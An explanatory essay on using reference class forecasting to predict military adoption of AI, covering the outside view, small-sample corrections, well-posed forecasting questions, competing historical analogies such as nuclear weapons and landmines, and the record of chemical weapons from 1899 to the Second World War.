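# Forecasting Military Use of AI from the Adoption of Past Weapons

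## What reference class forecasting is and what counts as military use of AI

Reference class forecasting is a method of predicting an outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases. Planners use it mostly to correct cost and time estimates for railways, roads and bridges, but the same reasoning applies to war. Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and to forecast the results, one can study how fast earlier weapons such as chemical weapons, landmines, armed drones and cyber tools spread, which limits on them held, and how often the people who promised to use them humanely kept their word.

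A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. For example, if four weapons in a hypothetical class of ten were never used in a major war, the base rate for that outcome is 40%.

### The inside view and the outside view

The idea behind reference class forecasting began in a report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how to improve the educated guesses behind military decisions. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides what a forecaster knows into singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional or base-rate information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author and the plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional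 information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when they have little of it and distributional information is available.

Kahneman and Tversky named the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers do this despite years of missing their own deadlines, and people often make the same error even when it hurts them, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. Kahneman and Tversky blamed the habit of working through a plan part by part. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one, and people don't do that sum intuitively. Kahneman and Tversky called this way of forecasting the internal approach and recommended an external one, which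 bases the forecast on how long such projects usually take. The two approaches are now known as the inside view and the outside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favourite illustration, which is about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Members of the team privately guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the curriculum expert among them how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had already known this when making a guess as optimistic as the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

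The outside view does not require a forecaster to throw the details away. Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for combining the two, and worked it for a publisher. An expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The expert also reckons to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfection. The corrected forecast moves that fraction of the way from the average to the hunch:

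4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the score is zero, the forecast is the class average. Hardly anyone has a track record of ranking new weapons by how they will turn out, so a forecast about military AI should presumably stay close to the base rate until there is good evidence for moving away from it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasting agents, includes instructions to start with the base rate and then consider the specifics.

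Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that a method that pulls every forecast toward the average will almost never predict something unprecedented. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks AI will change war more than any earlier weapon did. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a fallible forecaster can catch the few real exceptions only by wrongly declaring many ordinary cases exceptional, and that this trade is usually a bad one. If the exceptional outcome is a catastrophe, some false alarms may be worth accepting in order to prepare for it, but its severity is no reason to call it likely.

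Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that they had not systematically tested their procedures. Flyvbjerg later described an experiment that gives the procedures some support. New college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. A second group first had to report their own entrance scores and those of their peers. They were still overconfident, but their average rating was 20% lower.

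### From cost overruns to weapons programmes

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a three-step routine that doesn't require planners to guess what in particular will go wrong. First, the planner chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The planner then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as the share of projects that overran by more than 10% or 50%. Finally, the planner places the present project in that distribution.

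Reviewers at the engineering firm Ove Arup made the first practical use of the resulting figures in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the base cost had to be raised by 40%, to £357 million, for an even chance of covering the final cost, and by 57%, to about £400 million, for an 80% chance. On that basis, the promoter's £320 million had less than an even chance of being enough.

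*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) found that the tram Edinburgh eventually built overran by 52% in real terms. That figure falls between the two uplifts, but one project can't validate a method. In 2005, the tram's planners had classed the project as "standard civil engineering", a category that held just three projects in their data, all of them roads. Even transport planners face the reference class problem, because one case belongs to many classes with different base rates and the data alone can't determine which to use.

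Weapons programmes also run late. *Delusions of Success* (Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, 2022) applied reference class forecasting to 116 major US programmes that began between 1962 and 2012. About three in four reached initial service late, the average schedule overrun was 37.6%, and there was no visible trend over fifty years of reform. An earlier analysis of 50 missile programmes tried to predict schedules from technical characteristics and found no usable relationship, which is a fair argument for forecasting from how long past programmes took instead.

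Voth and colleagues use the SM-6, a naval air-defence missile, as their worked example. In June 2004 its managers planned for it to enter service in September 2010, 75 months later. Eighteen earlier missile programmes had run 37.2% over schedule on average. Adding that overrun to the plan gives about 103 months, or January 2013, and the missile entered service in November 2013. The outside view would have been off by ten months, compared with more than three years for the plan. But Voth and colleagues knew the outcome when they chose the case, so it is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a test of the method.

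In *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Ellis (2026) reports that US defence acquisition has not widely adopted reference class forecasting, mainly because analysts struggle to find comparable programmes in large, unstructured records. Ellis proposes using AI to assemble the reference classes, but the forecasts in the thesis are simulations and don't establish that this would work. Ellis also cites a fall in average British cost overruns from 38% to 5% after the government made the method compulsory. Some of that fall may have occurred simply because the method adds an uplift to the budget, and overruns are then measured against the larger figure.

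### What to do with very few cases

Weapons are harder to forecast from past cases than construction projects are, because the cases are few and influence one another. For example, diplomats sometimes model a new weapons treaty on the previous one. Unlike construction projects, weapons also involve adversaries, so what one side does with a weapon changes what the other side builds, bans or copies.

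Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest using at least 20 to 30 past projects. The list of weapons that usefully resemble military AI will probably be shorter than that. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how planners of fusion power stations, who have no finished plants to count, build mixed classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. This gives them a larger sample, but the projects in it are less similar to the one being forecast.

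For the small sample itself there is an old correction, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

estimated probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Suppose a forecaster has found five past weapons that states tried to ban, and none of the bans held. The raw base rate is 0%. A forecaster who relied on it would bet at any odds against a ban on a sixth weapon holding, and five cases can't justify that. Laplace's rule instead gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14%.

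The rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before counting the cases. It follows from assuming that every long-run rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updating on the cases. A forecaster could choose a different starting assumption, and with only five cases that choice changes the answer considerably. The rule helps when the list of weapons is short, but it treats the cases as independent draws from one pool and doesn't correct for the weapons' influence on one another.

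### Three kinds of military AI

A forecast also needs a definite subject, and "military AI" covers things with little in common beyond the software.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The Pentagon's similar definition, quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that there is no internationally agreed definition. The American one depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so fairly old equipment can qualify. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons already allowed supervised systems to choose and engage targets other than people when defending a crewed ship or base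 against very fast or numerous attacks.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. Israel's Gospel, for example, processes satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help with targeting, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

Back-office and logistics software does the work that any large organisation has to do. The Belfer Center's example is DART, a program the United States developed in the late 1980s to plan the transport of people and supplies. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (DefenseScoop, October 2026) describes a more recent example, a pilot programme that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information.

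A forecast for one of these may be badly wrong for another. Office software, for example, can reach everyone at once. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, promised commercial chatbots to all of its more than three million personnel in a January 2026 press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. A prediction that "most soldiers will use AI by 2030" could come true that way even if the military adopted no new weapons.

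Autonomous weapons and logistics software also fall under different rules. Under the 2012 directive, anyone in the department who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called that review "incredibly rigorous". The directive covered weapons, so a program that schedules trucks didn't need the review. Landmines may be a useful precedent for autonomous weapons, because they also go off without anyone approving the victim. A better precedent for logistics software is probably a general-purpose technology like electricity, which has many uses and keeps improving.

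Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in requiring a person's approval, so a force can turn one into the other without new hardware by dropping the approval step. Official definitions can change too. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Having a weapon, using it and promising to use it well

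Adoption means that one force takes a technology into service, diffusion is its spread across forces, and use is what they do with it in war. The United States adopted nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine states have them today, but no one has used one in war since August 1945. A forecaster could have predicted their diffusion exactly and still been wrong about their use. The Belfer Center notes that smaller states which could never afford to build their own AI models can now license commercial ones. That is a reason to expect faster diffusion, but it is little help in predicting what those states will do with the models in a war.

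Humanitarian promises also fall into two kinds, claims of humane effect and pledges of restraint. A claim of humane effect is a claim that a weapon will by its nature reduce death or suffering. The Belfer Center makes a cautious claim of this kind, suggesting that AI could lower the number of misidentified targets and the risk of unintended harm to civilians. A pledge of restraint is a commitment by a state, an armed force or a company to limit how a weapon is used. The five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020 are an example, and one of them requires that systems be built so that they can be switched off.

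A claim of humane effect is harder to check than a pledge, because someone has to find out who died and compare that with what other weapons would have done in the same place, which is hard even years afterwards. A forecaster can check a pledge by comparing it with later conduct. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models, but by the Belfer Center's account they have since dropped those bans. This is evidence that the pledges did not last, but it is not evidence either way on whether the models misidentify fewer people.

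## Writing the question and choosing the comparison cases

"How will militaries use AI?" is too vague to forecast usefully, because people could keep arguing about whether the forecast came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test is a quick way to spot such questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that has difficulty passing. It suggests asking narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

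A narrower question needs a date, a threshold and a source that settles it. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?", changes it to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, and then names the newspaper tracker that will supply the figure.

### Thresholds and sources

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) is a real and fairly careful question about first use, though an administrator later voided it. It covered one year, used a definition of autonomous weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and required a statement from someone with authority to speak on the matter. The UN had reported in March 2021 that a Turkish-made attack drone, the Kargu-2, was the first lethal autonomous drone used in war, in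 Libya, but it was unclear whether a person had been controlling it at the time, which was a good reason to require an official statement. However, a military can use such a drone and say nothing, so the question was partly about whether the military would disclose its use.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Naming a second source in advance would have helped.

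A threshold can also fail by being too easy to meet. The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. Read literally, that definition may include landmines, in which case a question about the first use of an autonomous weapon would resolve as "yes" the next time a person set one off. *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the common ways that questions about technology fail.

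In 2025 Metaculus asked when a G-20 country would field "fully-autonomous" lethal weapons with no person in the loop. The question drew 17 forecasters in its first year. Their combined forecast had a median of May 2031, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and another quarter after July 2037. Some of that spread presumably reflects uncertainty about technology and politics, but some may come from uncertainty about what "fully autonomous" means, since supervised defences on ships already choose their own targets.

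### Four model questions

The questions below cover four possible meanings of "use". The right-hand column gives the unit a forecaster would count in the historical record.

| Subject | Model question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Will a UN investigation published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 find that a state's forces attacked people with an autonomous weapon other than a mine? | Weapon |
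| Spread | Will the International Institute for Strategic Studies' 2031 inventory of armed forces show at least 20 states holding weapons from a list, fixed today, of models sold with an autonomous attack mode? | State |
| Survival of a limit | Will a binding treaty limiting autonomous weapons be in force on 31 December 2035, with no UN finding that a party has broken it? | Treaty |
| Civilian harm | In a named state's first war after 1 January 2027 with AI target selection, will the civilian share of deaths be at least ten percentage points lower than in its previous war, by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count on 31 December 2032? | War |

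The first question deliberately omits the word "first" because, after the Kargu-2 report, people could disagree about whether the first use had already happened. The last question is the weakest of the four because the civilian share of deaths could change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a state fighting one war in a desert and the next in a city. It also needs a rule for how to resolve it if the named state fights no war.

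The choice of unit can change the base rate. Suppose a treaty has 100 members and two of them break it. Counting by state gives 98% compliance, but counting by treaty, with any violation as a failure, gives one failure in one case. A forecaster needs the first figure to estimate whether a particular army will obey a ban, and the second to estimate whether every army will.

### The reference class problem

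Even with a well-written question, a forecaster must choose which past cases to count, and a puzzle from the philosophy of law shows how much the estimate can depend on that choice. Of the thousand people at a rodeo, only ten paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred, who was there, is both a Canadian and a Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the Scouts. The narrowest class, Canadian Boy Scouts, doesn't help because Alfred is its only member.

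Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens across a series of cases. *The reference class problem is your problem too*, by Alan Hájek, argues that versions of the rival theories have the same difficulty, including subjectivism, which defines probability as a degree of belief. So a forecaster who calls a probability a personal judgement still faces the problem.

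*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools alone can't solve the reference class problem for an individual case, although they can reduce it when a model makes many predictions. If two models disagree about many hospital patients, for example, researchers can check what happened to those patients and correct at least one of the models. Military AI is a single case, so more data analysis won't settle which comparison cases to use. By the time anyone could check the forecast against what happened, no one would need it.

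Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as the outside view. He called this "reference class tennis" and illustrated it with a dispute about whether AI that improves itself would transform the world. One participant classed that idea with earlier beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had supposedly come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with four past jumps in growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which would suggest an even bigger change.

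Yudkowsky accepted the outside view when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. For example, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, and when asked, they said this was when they usually finished. For anything much less repetitive, Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and make weak, vague predictions.

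Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already rejected such a strict standard, saying that there are many useful ways to compare cases that are not nearly identical. In reply to Yudkowsky's post, he recommended openly discussing the possible categories, what each one leaves out, and how well people have done when they relied on it.

Past weapons fail Yudkowsky's test, since a gas shell has little in common with a computer virus. But planners arrive at overoptimistic schedules by reasoning from causes alone, so giving up on comparison has risks too. Hanson's advice seems more useful here, as long as the forecaster says which shared feature is supposed to matter. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that anyone who picks a reference class already relies on some idea of what makes events similar.

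### Rival analogies for military AI

People who write about military AI often argue over which reference class to use. The ICRC treats autonomous weapons as weapons under the law of war, which makes other discrete weapons, such as missiles or torpedoes, the natural comparison. That comparison may work for a drone that picks its own targets, but it works much less well for software that ranks targets for a person or schedules trucks.

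In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. The same image recognition software can label holiday photos or drone footage. Ding and Dafoe have also used electricity as an analogy for thinking about AI and military power. If civilian companies keep leading and armies can adapt what they make, military AI should spread quickly and early adopters should struggle to keep their advantage. But Horowitz allowed that the most important military uses might have no civilian equivalent, which would make them harder for rivals to copy.

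Unlike electricity, AI may also work differently in military and civilian settings. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argued that commercial AI depends on plentiful data, many opportunities for training and the rule of law, all of which are scarcer in war. Since then the Pentagon has promised commercial chatbots to all its personnel, so the comparison with electricity looks quite good for office work. Lindsay's objection still matters for combat, where an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

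The most popular comparison is with nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, rely on it for three reasons: they consider the risks comparable in scale, they think nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival superpowers building agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The third reason makes the analogy useful for explanation, but it has no bearing on whether AI will turn out the same way. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it changes faster than nuclear weapons did. They set aside other analogies, including chemical weapons treaties, because using several would have fragmented a short paper, but a forecaster has less reason to leave them out.

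*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies are transformative and strategically important, have civilian and military uses, and came out of scientific breakthroughs. Often the argument is based on how much harm each could do. The works also list many differences, such as that software is difficult to monitor and that AI has prompted nothing like the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Most of the works are about governing AI in general, and the review excludes those that only argue for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons or military decision support.

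Hatz's main finding was that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn from approaches that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. These are reasonable grounds for using the analogy as a way of thinking, but none of them produces a base rate. Hatz also repeated Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about having a sample of one. Under Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count, a single case changes the estimate only a little. With no cases, the rule gives a probability of 50%. One success raises it to (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, and one failure lowers it to 33%.

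Two authors can both cite "the nuclear case" and record opposite outcomes, depending on which period they study. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. Hatz noticed that early studies of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI tended to look at the 1940s, and more recent ones at later treaties and institutions.

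The case for landmines is narrower. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the ICRC argued that mines and autonomous weapons share a basic problem, because the weapon itself triggers the strike and the user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target. The CCW is the 1980 treaty under which states negotiate about autonomous weapons by consensus. The ICRC's comparison seems right as a description of the legal problem, but the machines are less alike. Horowitz distinguished an explosive on a tripwire, which responds mechanically, from an autonomous system, which has some latitude in how it pursues a goal. A mine also stays where soldiers left it, sometimes for decades, while a drone can fly only until its battery runs out. A forecast of civilian harm based on mines could therefore be too high or too low.

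Cyber tools, like AI, are software, which states can copy and hide. Hatz's review includes a 2017 study in which Allen and Chan looked for lessons about AI in how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. Autonomous weapons are less like cyber tools because they need physical bodies built in factories, and they leave wreckage and casualties behind. The record of cyber tools is probably more useful for forecasting whether inspectors could find military AI than for forecasting how many people it will kill.

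### Choosing the cases

No analogy fits every question, so it makes sense to start with the outcome being forecast and list the features that could plausibly cause it. Whether a treaty survives, for example, might depend on how easily members can detect cheating, which has little to do with how fast soldiers learn to use a weapon. A class of comparison cases that works for one of the four model questions may therefore be useless for another.

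Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, did this for arms control agreements by picking out two features and explaining how each would affect inspections. If a military technology looks like its civilian version, states need more inspection to catch violations. If it is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty. When both are true, states need intrusive inspections but can't safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe called this combination the "dead zone".

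Next, the forecaster writes down the rules for including cases before looking at their outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe included technologies that states had used as distinct weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. They excluded parts, supporting equipment, means of production and enabling technologies such as electricity. This gave them 24 cases, with separate entries for chemical weapons, drones and cyber tools. Landmines have no separate entry, so a forecaster studying them would have to split a category and report the split.

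The rule excluding technologies like electricity matters a lot. Vaynman and Volpe estimated what would have happened if they had included them. Most of these technologies fall in the dead zone and no state has seriously considered limiting them, so the larger list would have seemed to support the theory more strongly. Vaynman and Volpe thought this would overstate the effect of technology, because states gain little by jointly giving up engines or semiconductors. In the same way, someone who wants to show that limits on AI are hopeless could include electricity, railways and the telegraph and get a long list of technologies that were never banned, even though no one had tried to ban them.

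Vaynman and Volpe also checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, to make sure it included whatever states had limited. This is a good way to find successes missing from the list, but a forecaster who copies it should look just as hard for weapons that states tried and failed to limit, because those attempts may have left no treaty text.

Writing the rules first is difficult with famous weapons because everyone already knows what happened to them. The forecaster can partly solve this by using a list that someone else compiled for a different purpose, or by having a colleague propose the rules without seeing the forecast. The forecaster then calculates an answer for each of several defensible classes and reports them all.

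### A worked example

The third model question is about a treaty on autonomous weapons. The features in the table below could affect both whether states agree on a treaty and whether they then keep to it. Legal scholars such as Watts and Crootof have proposed fuller sets of criteria, but these five features are enough to show the method. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Gas | Mines | Drones | Cyber tools | AI in autonomous weapons |
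|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Limited; unreliable and hard to control | Moderate, mainly in defence | High | High for spying, disputed in battle | High |
| Visibility | Symptoms and residues reveal its use | Hidden when laid, but injuries reveal them | Wreckage and video | Low, and hard to trace | The attack is visible, but often not who or what chose the target |
| Cost | Low for a state with a chemical industry | Very low | From hundreds of dollars to millions | High to develop, low to copy | Very high to train leading models, low to copy them |
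| Civilian use | The ingredients and plants, but not the weapon | Almost none | Wide | Wide | Very wide |
| Ease of verification | Fairly good | Moderate; stockpiles are countable but easy to hide | Poor | Very poor | Poor for software, better for large computing sites |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that many of the precursor chemicals and much of the equipment for making gas weapons have legitimate civilian uses, so the treaty body sends inspectors to the sites. War on the Rocks applies Vaynman and Volpe's two features to AI and places the most advanced computing somewhere in the middle, because a cluster of thousands of chips is at least a physical object. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would also have to cover the small computers inside the weapons, which would be much harder to inspect.

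The top row is the most open to dispute. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates the strategic value of AI as extreme and that of chemical and biological weapons as limited, and argues that their limited value made restraint easier. That may be right, but hindsight could easily have influenced the rating. Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and it is easier to call a weapon useless after most states have given it up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also observes that leading in AI brings prestige, while chemical weapons bring stigma. The stigma could be partly a result of the ban, in which case it shouldn't count as one of its causes.

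For the first half of the question, whether states ever agree on a binding treaty, the unit is the weapon. They have done so for gas and, in most countries, for antipersonnel mines. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements failed to emerge for drones and cyber weapons. Laplace's rule then gives the following estimates:

- All four weapons: (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 50%
- Only those with little direct civilian use, gas and mines: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75%
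- Only those that are hard to verify, drones and cyber tools: (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

AI looks more like drones and cyber tools in its civilian uses and in how hard limits on it are to verify, which is a reason to lean toward the lowest estimate. But that estimate is based on only two cases. A ban on biological weapons is also very hard to verify, yet states agreed to one in 1972, in a treaty that still has no standing inspection system. Adding biological weapons to the third class raises the estimate to (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%. An honest report would give the whole range, from 25% to 75%, and the choices that produce it. Weighting the classes is a separate calculation.

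Unlike the model question, these figures also have no deadline. States banned the use of gas in 1925, ten years after the first large attack with it, but did not agree to ban possession until 1993. An estimate for 2035 should therefore be lower than an estimate for "ever", and lower still once the forecaster multiplies it by the chance that the parties keep to the treaty. In 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. In 2025, the forecast stood at 5%, with 48 forecasters. That forecast covers one reluctant state and an earlier date, and a treaty could enter into force without the United States, as the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 did.

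## The record of chemical weapons

States first banned poison gas shells in 1899, before anyone had built one that worked, and they were still arguing about battlefield gas in November 2026. This long record lets a forecaster try out the outside view by choosing a year, forecasting from what people knew then, and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Forecasters today already know the outcomes, so their reconstructed forecasts probably look better than real ones would have.

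### 1900: a ban on shells that did not exist

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, barred its parties from using projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined the fighting.

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist and American delegate, voted against the declaration. He said that no gas shell was in practical use, so nobody could know whether it would decide battles or cause needless injury. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and armed forces now used both without scruple. He also found it illogical to object to gassing men when a navy could legally sink a warship at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors. In *Working Memoranda*, written for the American delegates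 to the next Hague conference in 1907, Davis reported that no government seemed even to have investigated gas shells, and he favoured dropping the declaration if anyone proposed to revise it. But the UK government (1907) joined the declaration that August.

A forecaster in 1900 had few weapons bans to learn from. Medieval popes had banned the crossbow, but armies adopted it anyway. European powers had banned small exploding bullets in 1868, and armies had not regularly fired them at people since. With one failure and one success, Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 50% chance that the ban on gas would hold. Mahan's first point was a reason for a lower estimate, because states rarely give up a weapon before they know how useful it is.

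The ban failed in the first major war, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant in October and 18,000 tear gas shells the following January, also without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine toward the enemy. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French soldiers.

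When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles. That reading was correct, though it didn't excuse the earlier shells. Britain released chlorine from its own canisters a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells and had stopped pretending to comply.

Captain William Crozier, another American delegate in 1899, had warned about this kind of evasion when the conference discussed bullets. He said that if a ban specifies details, people can usually avoid the details and still violate the principle. A forecaster who had asked whether anyone would break the declaration would have faced a dispute after Ypres, but could have avoided it by asking whether an army would kill soldiers with gas.

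### 1919: the next war

By the end of the First World War, the two sides had developed 21 toxic agents and fired them in 66 million shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people by Scharre and Lamberth's figures, less than 1% of the war's dead. The usual estimate of all gas casualties is about 1.3 million, so roughly 7% died.

In 1919 a forecaster would have expected gas to be used in the next great-power war. The main armies had all used it in the only such war since it became practical. From that single case, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 67%. An estimate of 80% or more would have seemed reasonable, since the factories existed and aircraft could now carry gas to cities.

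Some people thought this would be a good thing. Haldane (1925), in *Callinicus*, made the best-known case that gas was humane. J. B. S. Haldane was a British biochemist who had been wounded in the war, and he relied on the share of casualties who died:

| Weapon | Haldane's casualty figures | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | 150,000 British casualties | 1 in 40 |
| Chlorine and phosgene clouds | At least 20,000 British casualties | At least 1 in 4 |
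| Shells | None given | 1 in 3 |

By his count, only about one mustard gas casualty in 200 became permanently unfit. J. E. Mills of the US Chemical Warfare Service similarly reported, in remarks reposted by Old Magazine Articles, that 2% of American gas casualties had died, compared with more than 24% of battle casualties. The newspaper article *Gas Warfare Is Not Cruel* (1927) gave a higher British total, 170,000, but the same death rate of one in forty.

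The death rates may well be about right, but they don't show that gas made the war less deadly. Suppose shells hit 3,000 soldiers and kill 1,000 of them. The attacking army then adds mustard gas, which disables another 4,000, of whom 100 die. The share of casualties who die falls from 33% to about 16%, but 100 more soldiers die. Gas saves lives only if it replaces shells, and in the First World War armies mostly used the two together. Haldane himself described armies using mustard gas to weaken defenders in the days or weeks before an attack. If a shell then killed a man whom gas had weakened, his death was presumably recorded as a shell death.

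Haldane's figures also came from soldiers, most of whom had masks by the time mustard gas appeared in 1917. He admitted that London's civilians had none and that this was a "standing temptation" to an enemy, though he still expected explosives to do more harm to a city. A death rate also leaves out a good deal of suffering. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, describes Sergeant Sawyer Spence, who unknowingly lay in a contaminated shell hole in August 1918. Twelve days later he reached a hospital in Nottingham with one side of his back and his legs septic from the blisters. No one in 1925 could have counted the cancers that mustard gas can cause decades after exposure.

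Haldane had a stronger case for tear gas. In the Argonne in 1915, he wrote, German troops temporarily blinded a French force with it and captured about 2,400 men, almost all unwounded. He thought that banning eye protection and all shells except tear gas would make future wars humane, but he didn't expect anyone to adopt these rules. He also recalled a British general who turned down mustard gas in 1915 when he learned that it would disable men rather than kill them, which suggests that armies were not choosing weapons because they were humane.

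### 1939: the war in which armies held back

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but left states free to make and store them. Many states declared when they joined that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. Italy, a party to the Protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China.

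A forecaster in 1939 would therefore have counted a world war with widespread gas use and two recent wars in which a major power had used gas. The British government was worried enough to hand out tens of millions of gas masks. A forecast based on almost any reasonable reference class would have predicted gas warfare in Europe, and it would have been wrong. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, the main European belligerents did not use gas in battle. Away from the battlefield, Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them in gas chambers.

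By 1939, no state had started a gas war against an enemy with a large stock of its own. Germany's enemies had no chlorine ready to use in return in April 1915, and neither Ethiopia nor China had chemical weapons. A forecaster who noticed this pattern in 1939 would have made a lower estimate of the chance that gas would be used, but the pattern comes from only three cases and is much easier to see in hindsight.

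Fear of retaliation is one explanation for the restraint. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered it for an invasion of Japan, but each side in Europe knew that the other would reply in kind. However, the ability to retaliate did not stop either side from bombing the other's cities.

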